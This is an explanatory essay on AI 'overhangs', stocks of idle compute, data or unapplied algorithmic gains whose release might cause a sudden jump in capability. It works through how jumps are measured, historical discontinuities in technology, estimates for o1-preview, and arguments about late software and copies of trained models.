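# When unused capacity in AI produces a sudden jump in capability

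## Unused capacity in AI and why its release might matter

In AI, an overhang is a large stock of unused means of improving AI systems, such as idle chips or methods that nobody has applied, which would make the systems more capable once some obstacle goes away. The obstacle may be missing software, a legal limit, a shortage of money, or that no one has noticed what the unused means are worth. The unused means are the slack, and the removal of the obstacle is the release. Some people fear that a release would lift AI from a familiar level of capability to a far higher one in a single jump. Others expect developers to work through the same stock over months or years, so that AI passes through every level in between, though perhaps quickly.

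### What can lie unused

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, computing power ("compute"), algorithms and data drive progress in the most advanced AI systems. Developers use compute to train a model, which means fitting it to data, and use more each time the finished model answers a question. This second portion is called inference compute. The prompts and software tools used with a model also affect how much of its ability a user gets out of it. Any of these resources can go unused.

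The hardware case is easiest to see in 2020, soon after OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Andy Jones (2020) compared the model's cost with what large companies could spend. He estimated that its training compute cost about $5 million, roughly 1% of the chip maker Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and a similar amount on capital equipment. Any of them could have paid for a project a hundred times larger, though it would have taken about three months of Nvidia's data-centre sales, and Jones noted that several such projects at once could use up the supply.

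He also found unused capacity in data. A GPT-3 scaled up a thousandfold would need about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, and he estimated that a library of 130 million books holds more than that. Less unused text remains now. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect that after 2028 new text from the internet will no longer keep up with the amount needed to sustain even today's pace of AI progress.

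Algorithmic slack can come from something as ordinary as a training setting. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained well-known image-recognition networks with the settings suggested in a standard software library. Those settings cut the learning rate, which governs how large a correction a network makes at each step, by a factor of ten at fixed points. When the researchers lowered the rate smoothly instead, the same networks on the same hardware often needed two to four times less compute to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in the field.

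When an algorithm is still undiscovered, it is better to count as slack the performance that existing machines could gain from it, rather than the algorithm itself. For example, the supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 forum post by hippke, reported that the modern program Stockfish reaches the same strength on a 486 desktop processor from 1994. A PC three years older than the match was therefore powerful enough to play at Deep Blue's level, but the program did not yet exist. No one knows how much more performance better algorithms could get from existing machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, guess that language models learn "very roughly" 100,000 times less efficiently than humans do.

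Inference compute goes unused whenever a model answers once although its owner could pay for a hundred tries. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews experiments on coding problems in which researchers drew many answers from the same model and found more correct solutions. The gain grew with the logarithm of the number of tries. Ordinary users seem to use far less compute than they could. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) reports that the typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much thinking compute as the typical user.

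As for tools and prompts, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in December 2025 that he could be "10X more powerful" as a programmer if he properly combined what had become available over the past year. The figure is his impression, not a measurement, but some programmers who commented on *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, a forum post about his remark, felt the same. One of them suggested a small trick: telling a coding agent to review its own work.

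### Two meanings of the word

The older worry was about hardware overhang, which AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, defined in *Hardware overhang* (2018) as a situation where enough computers to run many copies of a powerful AI already exist by the time somebody writes the software. Their owners need only switch them to running it, so many powerful systems probably appear almost as soon as the first one does. If the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while. Shulman and Sandberg had already used the idea in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) to argue that if AI arrived late, it would arrive abruptly.

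Training a model takes far more hardware than running it, so a developer that has just trained a model can run many copies of it. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) guessed that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 graphics chips to train and about 8 to run. On those figures, the training cluster alone could run about 1,250 copies on the day training ended. Chan and colleagues make a comparable estimate for 2026, that one leading developer's compute would sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers once AI systems reach expert level in AI research, assuming running costs like today's. Running many copies suddenly increases the total amount of work done but doesn't make any single copy more capable, so a test given to one copy might not detect the jump.

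By 2023 the meaning of "compute overhang" had shifted. In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) reports that he asked friends what they understood by the term and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this a useless concept, because with good enough methods very little hardware would be needed. He proposed instead that a compute overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. AI Impacts measures this kind of overhang in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The central case is a legal cap on training runs. If chips and money accumulate while the cap is in force, and developers can train with a hundred times the compute once the government lifts it, the overhang was two orders of magnitude.

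Below, "overhang" covers both usages, whether the release yields more copies or a bigger model. It does not cover what OpenAI calls the "capability overhang", the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people and businesses get from them. Closing that gap may matter a great deal to an economy without making the best system any better. The two kinds of overhang overlap a little, since a clever arrangement of tools like the one Karpathy had in mind can both close that gap and improve the best system.

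*Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, from a 2014 online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argued that developers had probably already used up the overhangs of hardware and content, and that these were one-off events anyway. The first claim has not held up well, since GPT-3 and its successors went on to absorb a great deal of both, but it is still true that an overhang is a stock that can be used only once.

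### A step and a steep climb

Suppose an obstacle falls on 1 January, and that the slack behind it is worth three years of progress at the old pace. Ordinary work adds one more year's worth by December. At least two histories fit these facts. In one, capability creeps along as before until a developer finishes a new system on 30 June that puts all the slack to use at once. In the other, developers feed the slack in evenly from January on. Counting capability in years of earlier progress, the two run like this:

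| Date | Step | Steep climb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 0 | 0 |
| 31 March | 0.25 | 1 |
| 30 June, before the new system | 0.5 | 2 |
| 30 June, after the new system | 3.5 | 2 |
| 30 September | 3.75 | 3 |
| 31 December | 4 | 4 |

Both histories make four years' progress in one year, so they look the same if you compare only the start and end of that year. The left-hand history contains a jump, while the right-hand history is a fast catch-up. The size of a jump is the number of years of earlier progress it skips, which is three here.

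A government would have more warning in the steep climb than in the sudden jump. In the steep climb, an official who learns in March that systems have made a year's progress in three months would have nine months left to act. In the sudden jump, the official would see nothing unusual in March. The leading developer would also have a larger lead after the jump. On 1 July, it would be three years ahead of everyone else at the old rate of progress, whereas in the steep climb a rival three months behind would trail by one year at that rate. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post on his work with Shulman, Sandberg worried that a sharp breakthrough would bring strong first-mover advantages, and with them an incentive to compromise on safety.

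A sudden jump might also leave researchers without weaker systems to study first. In the steep climb, systems at levels 1, 2 and 3 all exist for a time, and researchers can find out how they fail. Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on a similar sequence, in which AI systems that developers have already aligned (made to try to do what their overseers intend) are expected to help align their successors. Helpers three years behind the system they are meant to check would have a harder job. The plan also assumes that capability will not make large, discontinuous jumps "given continuous inputs" of compute and research effort, but the release of an overhang could make an input discontinuous.

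Still, the difference between a sudden jump and steady progress is easy to overrate. Four years of progress in one year would strain institutions whether it came steadily or in one jump, and the dangers that Chan and colleagues describe come from compressing years of progress into months, whether or not there is a jump. AI Impacts asks how much better it is to spread two years' worth of progress over two years than to have none for two years and then all of it at once, but leaves the question open.

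### Training compute, scaling laws and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For the most compute-intensive models it has grown about fivefold a year, by the figure in the *International AI Safety Report*. A scaling law is a formula, drawn from experiments, that relates this quantity to how well the model does. The usual yardstick is the loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next word. In its simplest form the law reads

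loss = k × C^(−a)

where C is training compute and k and a are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If a were 0.05, say, every tenfold increase in compute would take about 11% off the loss, whether the increase began from a small model or a huge one. Google DeepMind's review cites a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues in which trends of this kind held over six orders of magnitude. Loss is not the same thing as skill, but the review also reports that average benchmark performance is fairly predictable from compute.

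Under a law like this, loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but not necessarily over time. If the largest training run grows fivefold every year, loss falls gradually. If a developer instead makes the run a hundred times larger in one step, the new model's loss may still lie on the same curve, but nobody will have trained the models in between.

Better algorithms complicate the count, because they reduce the compute that a given result takes. The standard remedy is to multiply the two:

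effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes a gain in effective compute as the increase in training compute that the old algorithms would have needed to reach the same performance. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018. Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold over those six years, which implies that better algorithms contributed a factor of 25.

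The usual reference for language models is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute required for a given performance halves about every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their estimate as 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. That is a 2.7-fold gain per year, with a range from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. These figures are uncertain, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites yearly estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware (1.5), larger spending (2.5) and better algorithms (3), and rounds the product down to tenfold growth in effective compute per year.

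Dividing the logarithm of an overhang by the logarithm of that yearly growth rate gives the number of years of progress the overhang represents. At tenfold growth a year, a hundredfold overhang equals two years of progress. If the true rate were twentyfold, it would equal about a year and a half.

Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency gives only an approximation of capability. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of an innovation that saves a factor of two on a small model and a factor of ten on a very large one. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, find that most historical efficiency gains depend on scale in a similar way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme version, in which better algorithms help only up to a ceiling set by the available compute. If compute in that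 model is 10 and algorithmic efficiency climbs from 1 to 100, capability rises from 10 to only 100, because the ceiling is the square of compute. The later improvements go unused until compute increases. Raising compute to 100 then lifts capability to 10,000, a hundredfold gain where simple multiplication would predict a tenfold one.

If real systems lean that way, counting only idle chips understates an overhang. The same work suggests a reason to doubt that they would lean so far. Developers with fixed compute might turn to algorithms that suit small training runs, and so gradually use up their spare capacity.

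## What counts as a jump, and how rare jumps are

In the two invented histories above, we knew the old pace of progress, so the three-year jump was easy to measure. With real data, we have to estimate the old pace first, and different reasonable estimates can make the same jump look several times larger or smaller.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts developed its measure for a long search through the history of technology. In its simplest form it is

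size of jump in years = (new value − value on the old trend) ÷ earlier yearly rate

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The old trend would have reached 610, so the excess is 190 units, a jump of 95 years at the old rate. If the trend is exponential, the same calculation is done on logarithms. Suppose a quantity doubles every ten years, and an invention makes it eight times as large as it was five years earlier. Those three doublings would have taken thirty years on the old trend and took only five, so the jump is 25 years.

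The researchers chose the old trend by judgement. They used a straight line or an exponential unless the data very clearly followed another curve, and averaged the rate over whichever past period seemed relevant. One surprising point did not make them change the trend, but two in a row generally did. They did not score points with fewer than two predecessors, since these had no trend to depart from.

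AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years of progress moderate and one of 100 years or more large. It also calls a jump robust if a researcher judged the new point to be a clear departure from a well-established trend. In sparse or noisy data, a point can land far ahead of the best-guess trend line without being very surprising.

The formula compares the new value with where the trend would have been by now, so progress that only makes up for lost time doesn't count as a jump. If a technology stands still for a century and then returns to its old trend in one step, the size of the jump is zero. Developers could therefore use up the overhang from a pause in a single day without causing a jump in this sense, as long as AI only returned to its old trend.

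### How big a jump was o1-preview?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, combines results from more than fifty benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, o1-preview scores 135.77. The previous record holder, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores 130.00 and came out 84 days earlier.

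The earlier yearly rate depends on the period measured. Epoch AI has put progress before April 2024 at about 8 points a year, using data from December 2021 onward. But from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by only 3.81 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year. Measured only from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus took the lead, the rate was 11.4 points a year.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Trend value, 12 September 2024 | Excess of o1-preview | Size of jump |
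|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to April 2024 | 8 | 131.8 | 3.9 | 0.5 years |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 130.7 | 5.1 | 1.7 years |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 132.6 | 3.2 | 0.3 years |

The largest answer is about six times the smallest, though all three come from the same index. The middle row is high because its trend starts at GPT-4, which was far ahead of its rivals. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for 352 days. The median lead since then has been about seven weeks. A trend that starts from an unusually good model looks flat, which makes the next advance look large. If o1-preview is replaced with o1-mini, which came out the same day and scored slightly higher, the first two rows become 0.6 and 2.0 years.

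The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for o1-preview runs from 132.21 to 139.26, which on the middle trend allows a jump of between 0.5 and 2.9 years. Using scores from an older edition of the index, reported in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, would lower the middle figure from 1.7 to 1.4 years. GPT-4's interval is a bigger problem because it extends up to 130.06. If that were GPT-4's true score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have made no advance on it, and the formula would divide by zero.

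On this index, o1 looks more like the start of a steeper climb than a jump. Epoch fitted a line to the record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and calculated the range in which the next such model should fall 90% of the time. In mid-September 2024, the line was at 132.7 and the range was 127.4 to 137.8. Both o1 models fall inside that range. The slope changed much more clearly than the level. The record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

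The date of the change is less certain, because Epoch AI's older analysis puts the acceleration in April 2024, five months before o1. Epoch's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which describes the approach behind the index, reports a test for a single breakpoint but notes that real accelerations might be more continuous.

### Whether ten years is the right cutoff for AI

All of these figures fall far short of the ten-year minimum that AI Impacts sets for counting a jump. On the middle trend, the slowest of the three, o1-preview would have needed a score of about 161 to make a ten-year jump, which would barely have counted as moderate. No model scored that high until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, nineteen months after o1-preview. At 8 points a year, the required score is about 212, and the highest in Epoch's data of September 2026 is 162.5.

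The cutoff looks just as demanding when expressed as unused capacity, or overhang. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a ten-year jump requires a ten-billionfold overhang. A thousandfold overhang, released all at once, would produce only a three-year jump.

AI Impacts set its cutoff for trends that in some cases run for thousands of years, where a decade is a short time. The cutoff for AI should be shorter, but then more noise would be counted as jumps. With a one-year cutoff, o1-preview would count as a jump on one of the three trends but not on the other two. A cutoff of two or three years seems more useful, provided that the new model's result also falls outside the range that the old trend predicts.

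### The search through history

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs. The group began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, which it collected by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and looking for abrupt graphs in Google's image search. It dropped or postponed many of these for lack of data. Twenty of the trends contain at least one jump of ten years or more. The 88 such jumps came from 63 separate events, since one event can show up in several trends. Ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust.

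Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, goes through the ten:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC (height of structures)
- the steamship *Great Eastern* (size of ships)
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858, and the second, 1866 (speed of a short message)
- the Paris Gun of the First World War (altitude)
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 (speed of crossing)
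- the George Washington Bridge (length of span)
- nuclear weapons, 1945 (explosive power for a given weight)
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 (speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic)
- the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 (temperature at which a material still conducts without resistance)

Some jumps are enormous. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives improved from roughly half the power of TNT to twice its power per unit of weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

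At least one of the ten looks like the release of an overhang. The Paris Gun fired a shell 25 miles up, when the previous record known to AI Impacts was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but that nobody had thought it worth building. It carried a small payload, wore out its barrels and could hit nothing smaller than a city, but it was good enough for the German army's aim of frightening Parisians. If she is right, the overhang was engineering skill that had gone unused for lack of demand.

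The size of a jump can depend heavily on the shape of the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it used the trend in the Royal Navy's largest warships. If that trend is treated as exponential, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the warships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. If ships in general followed the same curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

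Grace also noticed that jumps tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change of rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and with YBa2Cu3O7 the rate rose to 5.7 degrees a year. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress.

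Only two of the trends were about AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. AlexNet did not reach the cutoff whether AI Impacts used its error rate, the logarithm of that rate or its inverse, but AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with. The best chess program's rating rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, with the most visible jump in 2007 or 2008. AI Impacts has put the size of that jump at four years in one place and a little over five in another. Four or five years would be a very large jump in today's AI, so it is only weakly reassuring that neither trend had a ten-year jump.

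### How the choice of measure makes or hides a jump

Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destructive power, though the evidence for this is poor. So a jump worth some 7,000 years of progress on one measure may have been no progress on another. Similarly, the first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, which was far faster than any ship, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea.

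Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 probably caused a jump of 10 to 25 years in the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, though the data are doubtful. American cotton production, which mattered more to the economy, was already growing very fast and seems to have continued on the same trend. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis.

This seems to be a general pattern. AI Impacts sorted its measures by how close they come to the purpose of the activity. The 16 it calls product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. One likely reason is that a designer can greatly improve one feature by giving up others. The makers of the Paris Gun gave up payload and accuracy for range. The *Great Eastern* was huge, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. AI developers can make similar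 trades. A model that thinks for longer before it answers costs more to run, so the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview might look smaller in performance per dollar.

A measure that starts from zero causes a different problem. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of the number of Xootr scooters in the world, which presumably went from zero to one on the first day of production. Because the earlier rate of progress was zero, that first scooter represented infinitely many years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts excludes such cases because everything that exists was new at some point.

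Some people worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be the first of an important new kind of technology, and start at a high level in some ability that no machine had before. AI Impacts replies that if the ability mattered, the jump should also appear in a broader measure with a longer history, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. This is a good reply, but it depends on somebody having tracked the broader measure. A new ability could also still start high if its early effect on that measure were small. Whether some abilities appear suddenly as models grow is a separate question, discussed below under thresholds.

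Coarse sampling can also create a jump in the data. AI Impacts had figures for European book production only every fifty or a hundred years. Shortly after the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of production fell from 104 years to 43. Even if growth was perfectly smooth from then on, a century at the new rate would equal 242 years at the old one, so figures taken once a century would show a jump 142 years ahead of the old trend. Figures taken every ten years would first show a jump of 14 years, and yearly figures would first show one of less than a year and a half. Grace therefore does not count the press's effect on book production as robust, and sees a new growth rate as its clearer effect.

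The ECI has far less of this problem because new records arrive every few weeks. But it includes a model only after its results are public, so several months of steady work inside a company can appear as a single step.

### How often jumps happen

AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 32% of its trends. The chance of such a jump in a given trend was about 0.1% per year. These jumps made up 1.4% of new data points and 14% of all the progress in an average trend. The 14% figure is the most relevant to whether AI will pass a particular level, such as human ability in some field, during a jump. In these trends, a level picked at random had about a 14% chance of falling inside a large, robust jump.

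The yearly rate and the rate per data point give very different forecasts for a field that breaks records as often as AI does. Seventeen models took the lead on the ECI between February 2024 and June 2026. If each had a 1.4% chance of being a large, robust jump, the chance of at least one would have been about 21%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been about 0.2%. The 21% figure is surely too high, because a new record after seven weeks represents much less progress than one after twenty years. The 0.2% figure may be too low, since Grace's yearly average includes long periods before 1800 when both progress and data were scarce.

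All these rates also come from trends that the researchers picked because they expected jumps, so AI Impacts treats them as rough upper limits. Earlier, when it had verified only about five jumps of ten years or more, the group called the base rate for all technologies "extremely low" and found no convincing argument that AI would be different. After the full search, Grace thought jumps were still not that common but more common than she had believed, partly because many turned up where nobody had been looking.

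Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read about each one and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of those would count as large and robust under AI Impacts' rules, which gives 4 in 50, or roughly 10%.

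An AI Impacts researcher who compared the two lists found eight technologies on both. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three of those seven. That is 43%, somewhat more than the third Sempere had guessed, but seven cases are too few to show much.

Sempere acknowledges that his method has weaknesses of its own. His interest in jumps may lead him to see too many of them, and Wikipedia's editors may favour inventions that are famous or from English-speaking countries. He also judged whole technologies, whereas AI Impacts judged single measures, and a jump can occur in more places across a whole technology.

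To get a yearly rate, he excluded printing and counted from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that was later. The first big jump came after 88 years on average, which is a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that has one at all. Multiplying this by the 10% gives 0.1% a year for a technology about which nothing else is known, the same as AI Impacts' figure.

For AI, Sempere raised the 10% to 30% and the 1% to 2%, which multiply to 0.6% a year. He said he had no principled way of doing this and relied on his experience as a forecaster. One of his reasons was that GPT-3 might have been a jump for language models. Readers objected that GPT-3 had simply followed a known scaling law, with more money behind it. Neither Sempere nor AI Impacts counted jumps of two or three years, so there is no historical base rate for the size of jump that a hundredfold or thousandfold compute overhang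 would produce.

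## Why an overhang alone is not enough, and what thresholds add

Without a historical base rate, the argument that an overhang would cause a jump has to rest on how people would use up the overhang. An early and influential version of this argument concerns software that arrives late.

### Late software and idle hardware

Shulman and Sandberg began with a forecast that Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and others had made in various forms. These forecasters expected computers as powerful as a human brain to become cheap within a few decades, and someone to write the software for human-level AI within about twenty years after that. They concluded that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Critics usually attacked the software step, since people can own a powerful computer without knowing how to program human-level AI.

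Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer*, gives some evidence for the critics' view. Computing hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. The speakers suspected that progress in AI depended on rare inventions that have to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot replace a thousand people working for ten, because researchers need the results of one experiment before they can design the next.

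They then asked how much hardware would be available when human-level AI first ran:

1. An AI system achieves more with more hardware, because its owner can run it faster, run more copies or make it bigger.
2. If hardware is the bottleneck, somebody builds human-level AI as soon as a large project can afford the machines. The project has no machines to spare, so growth from then on is only as fast as the growth of hardware.
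3. If software is the bottleneck, hardware goes on improving past that point while researchers look for the missing ideas.
4. When they find the ideas, they have far more hardware than one human-level system needs, and can run many copies or a much faster version almost at once.

So an early arrival should be gradual and a late one sharp. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth arrival.

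Suppose that in 2030 the largest project can just afford to run one human-level AI, and that hardware per dollar doubles every two years. If the software is ready in 2030, the project runs one copy that year, two in 2032 and four in 2034. If the software takes until 2050, the project starts with 1,024 copies. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, similarly argued that if software is what holds AI back, then by the time somebody has designed it, there may be hardware that runs it much faster than a human thinks.

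The evidence for step 3 is weaker now than it was in 2010. It was reasonable then to say that better hardware did little for AI in many fields, but researchers have since found scaling laws under which extra compute improves language models quite reliably. Developers have therefore used new hardware as it arrived rather than leaving it idle until the software was finished. The conditional part of the argument still holds. If some crucial piece of software makes existing hardware useful for the first time, that hardware will already be available.

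### The slightly worse system that comes first

The story of the late, sharp arrival goes straight from programs that can't use the hardware to one that uses it very well. But there might be a program in between, which uses the same hardware less well and arrives a little earlier. The argument for expecting one has four premises:

- The best system depends on many separate improvements, and a system that lacks a few of them still works, only less well.
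- The weaker system is easier to make, so it becomes possible sooner.
- It can run on the same idle hardware, and it gains enough from doing so to be worth building.
- Enough people are trying that one of them builds it soon after it becomes possible.

If all four are true, a series of progressively more capable systems each use some of the overhang before the best system appears. AI passes through the intermediate levels, though it may do so quickly.

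*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the difference between sudden and merely fast progress, uses the history of technology to defend the first two premises. If people can do something well in a year, they can usually do it slightly less well in 0.9 years. The essay uses guns as an example of ordinary progress. The fifteenth-century arquebus was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it was slower to fire and much less accurate. Muskets and then rifles followed. Each was a new invention, but guns as a whole improved without an obvious break.

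The fourth premise failed for the Wright brothers' aircraft. So few people were working on powered flight that one small team could make several advances in a row, including a wind tunnel for testing wing shapes, a light enough engine and a method of control. There was also little to build between a glider and an aeroplane. The first premise failed for nuclear weapons, because a fission chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out, and a bomb that lacks an essential part does not work. According to the essay, AI is unlikely to resemble the Wright brothers' case because so many developers stand to profit from a slightly worse system, so the argument is mostly about whether AI resembles the bomb.

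One reply to the predecessor argument is that there can be no weaker predecessor if using the overhang depends on a single insight. Any system that arrives slightly earlier either lacks the insight and can't use the hardware, or has it and is already far ahead of everything before it.

This argument works if the insight is all or nothing. Usually, though, the first system to use an insight is a poor one. For example, the 44-fold saving in compute described above came after AlexNet. A jump depends on how well the first system with the insight uses the slack, which the dilemma does not address.

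Even if there is a predecessor, it might not give much warning. The forum post *takes on takeoff* points out that almost every idea builds on an earlier one, but there are so many ideas that it's hard to tell beforehand which will lead to the one that works.

AI Impacts considered the extreme case, in which intelligence is so simple that somebody could discover it in one step. Evolution produced intelligence relatively quickly, and some people think the mental operations needed for the game Go could be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. AI Impacts answered that people have discovered many simple things before and large jumps have still been rare. That record lowers the odds of a large jump but provides little information about AI in particular.

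### How many insights are left

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a 2021 post from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, tries to relate the size of each jump to the number of breakthroughs remaining. It assumes that the breakthroughs are all about the same size, so the fewer there are, the more each one contributes. If human-level AI is ten years of progress away, five breakthroughs would give jumps of two years each, while fifty would give steps of about ten weeks.

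The project counted three major paradigms in AI so far (hand-coded knowledge, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs. It called the number still needed "few" if AI required at most two more paradigms and nine more breakthroughs, and "intermediate" if it required three to nine paradigms and ten to a hundred breakthroughs. These numbers are placeholders because the team had not settled what counts as a fundamental breakthrough, and a different way of counting could easily move AI from one category to the other.

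The project also allowed that the last step could be much larger than the rest, and compared it to adding a machine's missing gear. Its likely example is whole brain emulation, the simulation of a particular brain in software. A team that had done 99% of the work would presumably have far less than 99% of a working mind's abilities.

For AI more generally, the project quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who listed four things still missing: understanding of language or common sense, learning that accumulates, the discovery of hierarchy, and managing one's own mental activity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano would expect an AI with three of the four to be reasonably capable, while researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would expect it to be much less capable. Language models have since made great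 progress on the first item, and people found them useful long before anyone had completed the list. This is some evidence for Christiano's view, although it can't rule out a large effect from the last item.

### Copies of a trained model

Spare hardware can exist even when software progress has not lagged behind, because the machines that trained a model can run copies of it afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this point in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly argues that, shortly after AI systems can fully automate AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

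AI Impacts answers that nearly all software is expensive to write and cheap to copy. If cheap copying alone caused jumps in capability, they would be common. When somebody releases a better audio player, millions of machines could run it, but each already has a player that is only slightly worse, so people are in no hurry to switch. Even if they all switched at once, music would sound only slightly better.

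The same reasoning applies to the 1,250 copies of GPT-4 that its training cluster could supposedly run. If the previous model needed about as much compute to run, the cluster could have run about as many copies of that model, so the only gain from switching to GPT-4 is the difference in quality between the two models.

AI Impacts accepts that human-level software would spread fast and cause a jump if it appeared in a world with nothing close to it. But that software would already be a jump in quality before anyone copied it. Copying can make a jump bigger, but the group found it hard to see how it could start one. The group was less confident in this objection when the argument was specifically about hardware left over from training, and said it might have missed a stronger form of the argument.

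An overhang may produce a larger jump when the previous model could not do the job at all. Suppose a company wants systems that can finish a piece of research without help, and the previous model falls just short. When a slightly better model succeeds, the number of usable researchers goes from zero to 1,250, even though each is only a little better than before. The audio player is a poor analogy here because a slightly worse one still plays music.

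AI Impacts partly answers this too. Human skill varies widely, and the gap between people and machines differs from task to task, so "good enough to replace a human" is not a single level. People can also use a system before it can replace them, as drivers did when they navigated by computer long before computers could drive. But some strengths are hard to use this way. If a computer reacts very fast but can't drive safely, a human driver can't make use of its reaction speed, so that strength may go unused until the rest of the system is good enough.

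### How an overhang enlarges a jump

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, from the modelling project, draws a similar conclusion about idle hardware in general. It describes a large hardware overhang as one way the first human-level AI might quickly become far more powerful. But the overhang is not enough by itself, because developers who approach human level slowly might learn to use more and more of the hardware along the way. If capability leaps ahead for some other reason, the overhang makes the leap much larger.

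Some simple arithmetic shows the difference. Suppose that better software is worth a factor of ten in efficiency, and that it also allows developers to use a thousand times as much hardware, if that hardware is lying idle. The improvement may come as one advance or as ten equal ones. At tenfold growth in effective compute a year, the size of each step is:

| | No idle hardware | Thousandfold overhang |
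|---|---|---|
| Ten equal advances | 0.1 years each | 0.4 years each |
| One advance | 1 year | 4 years |

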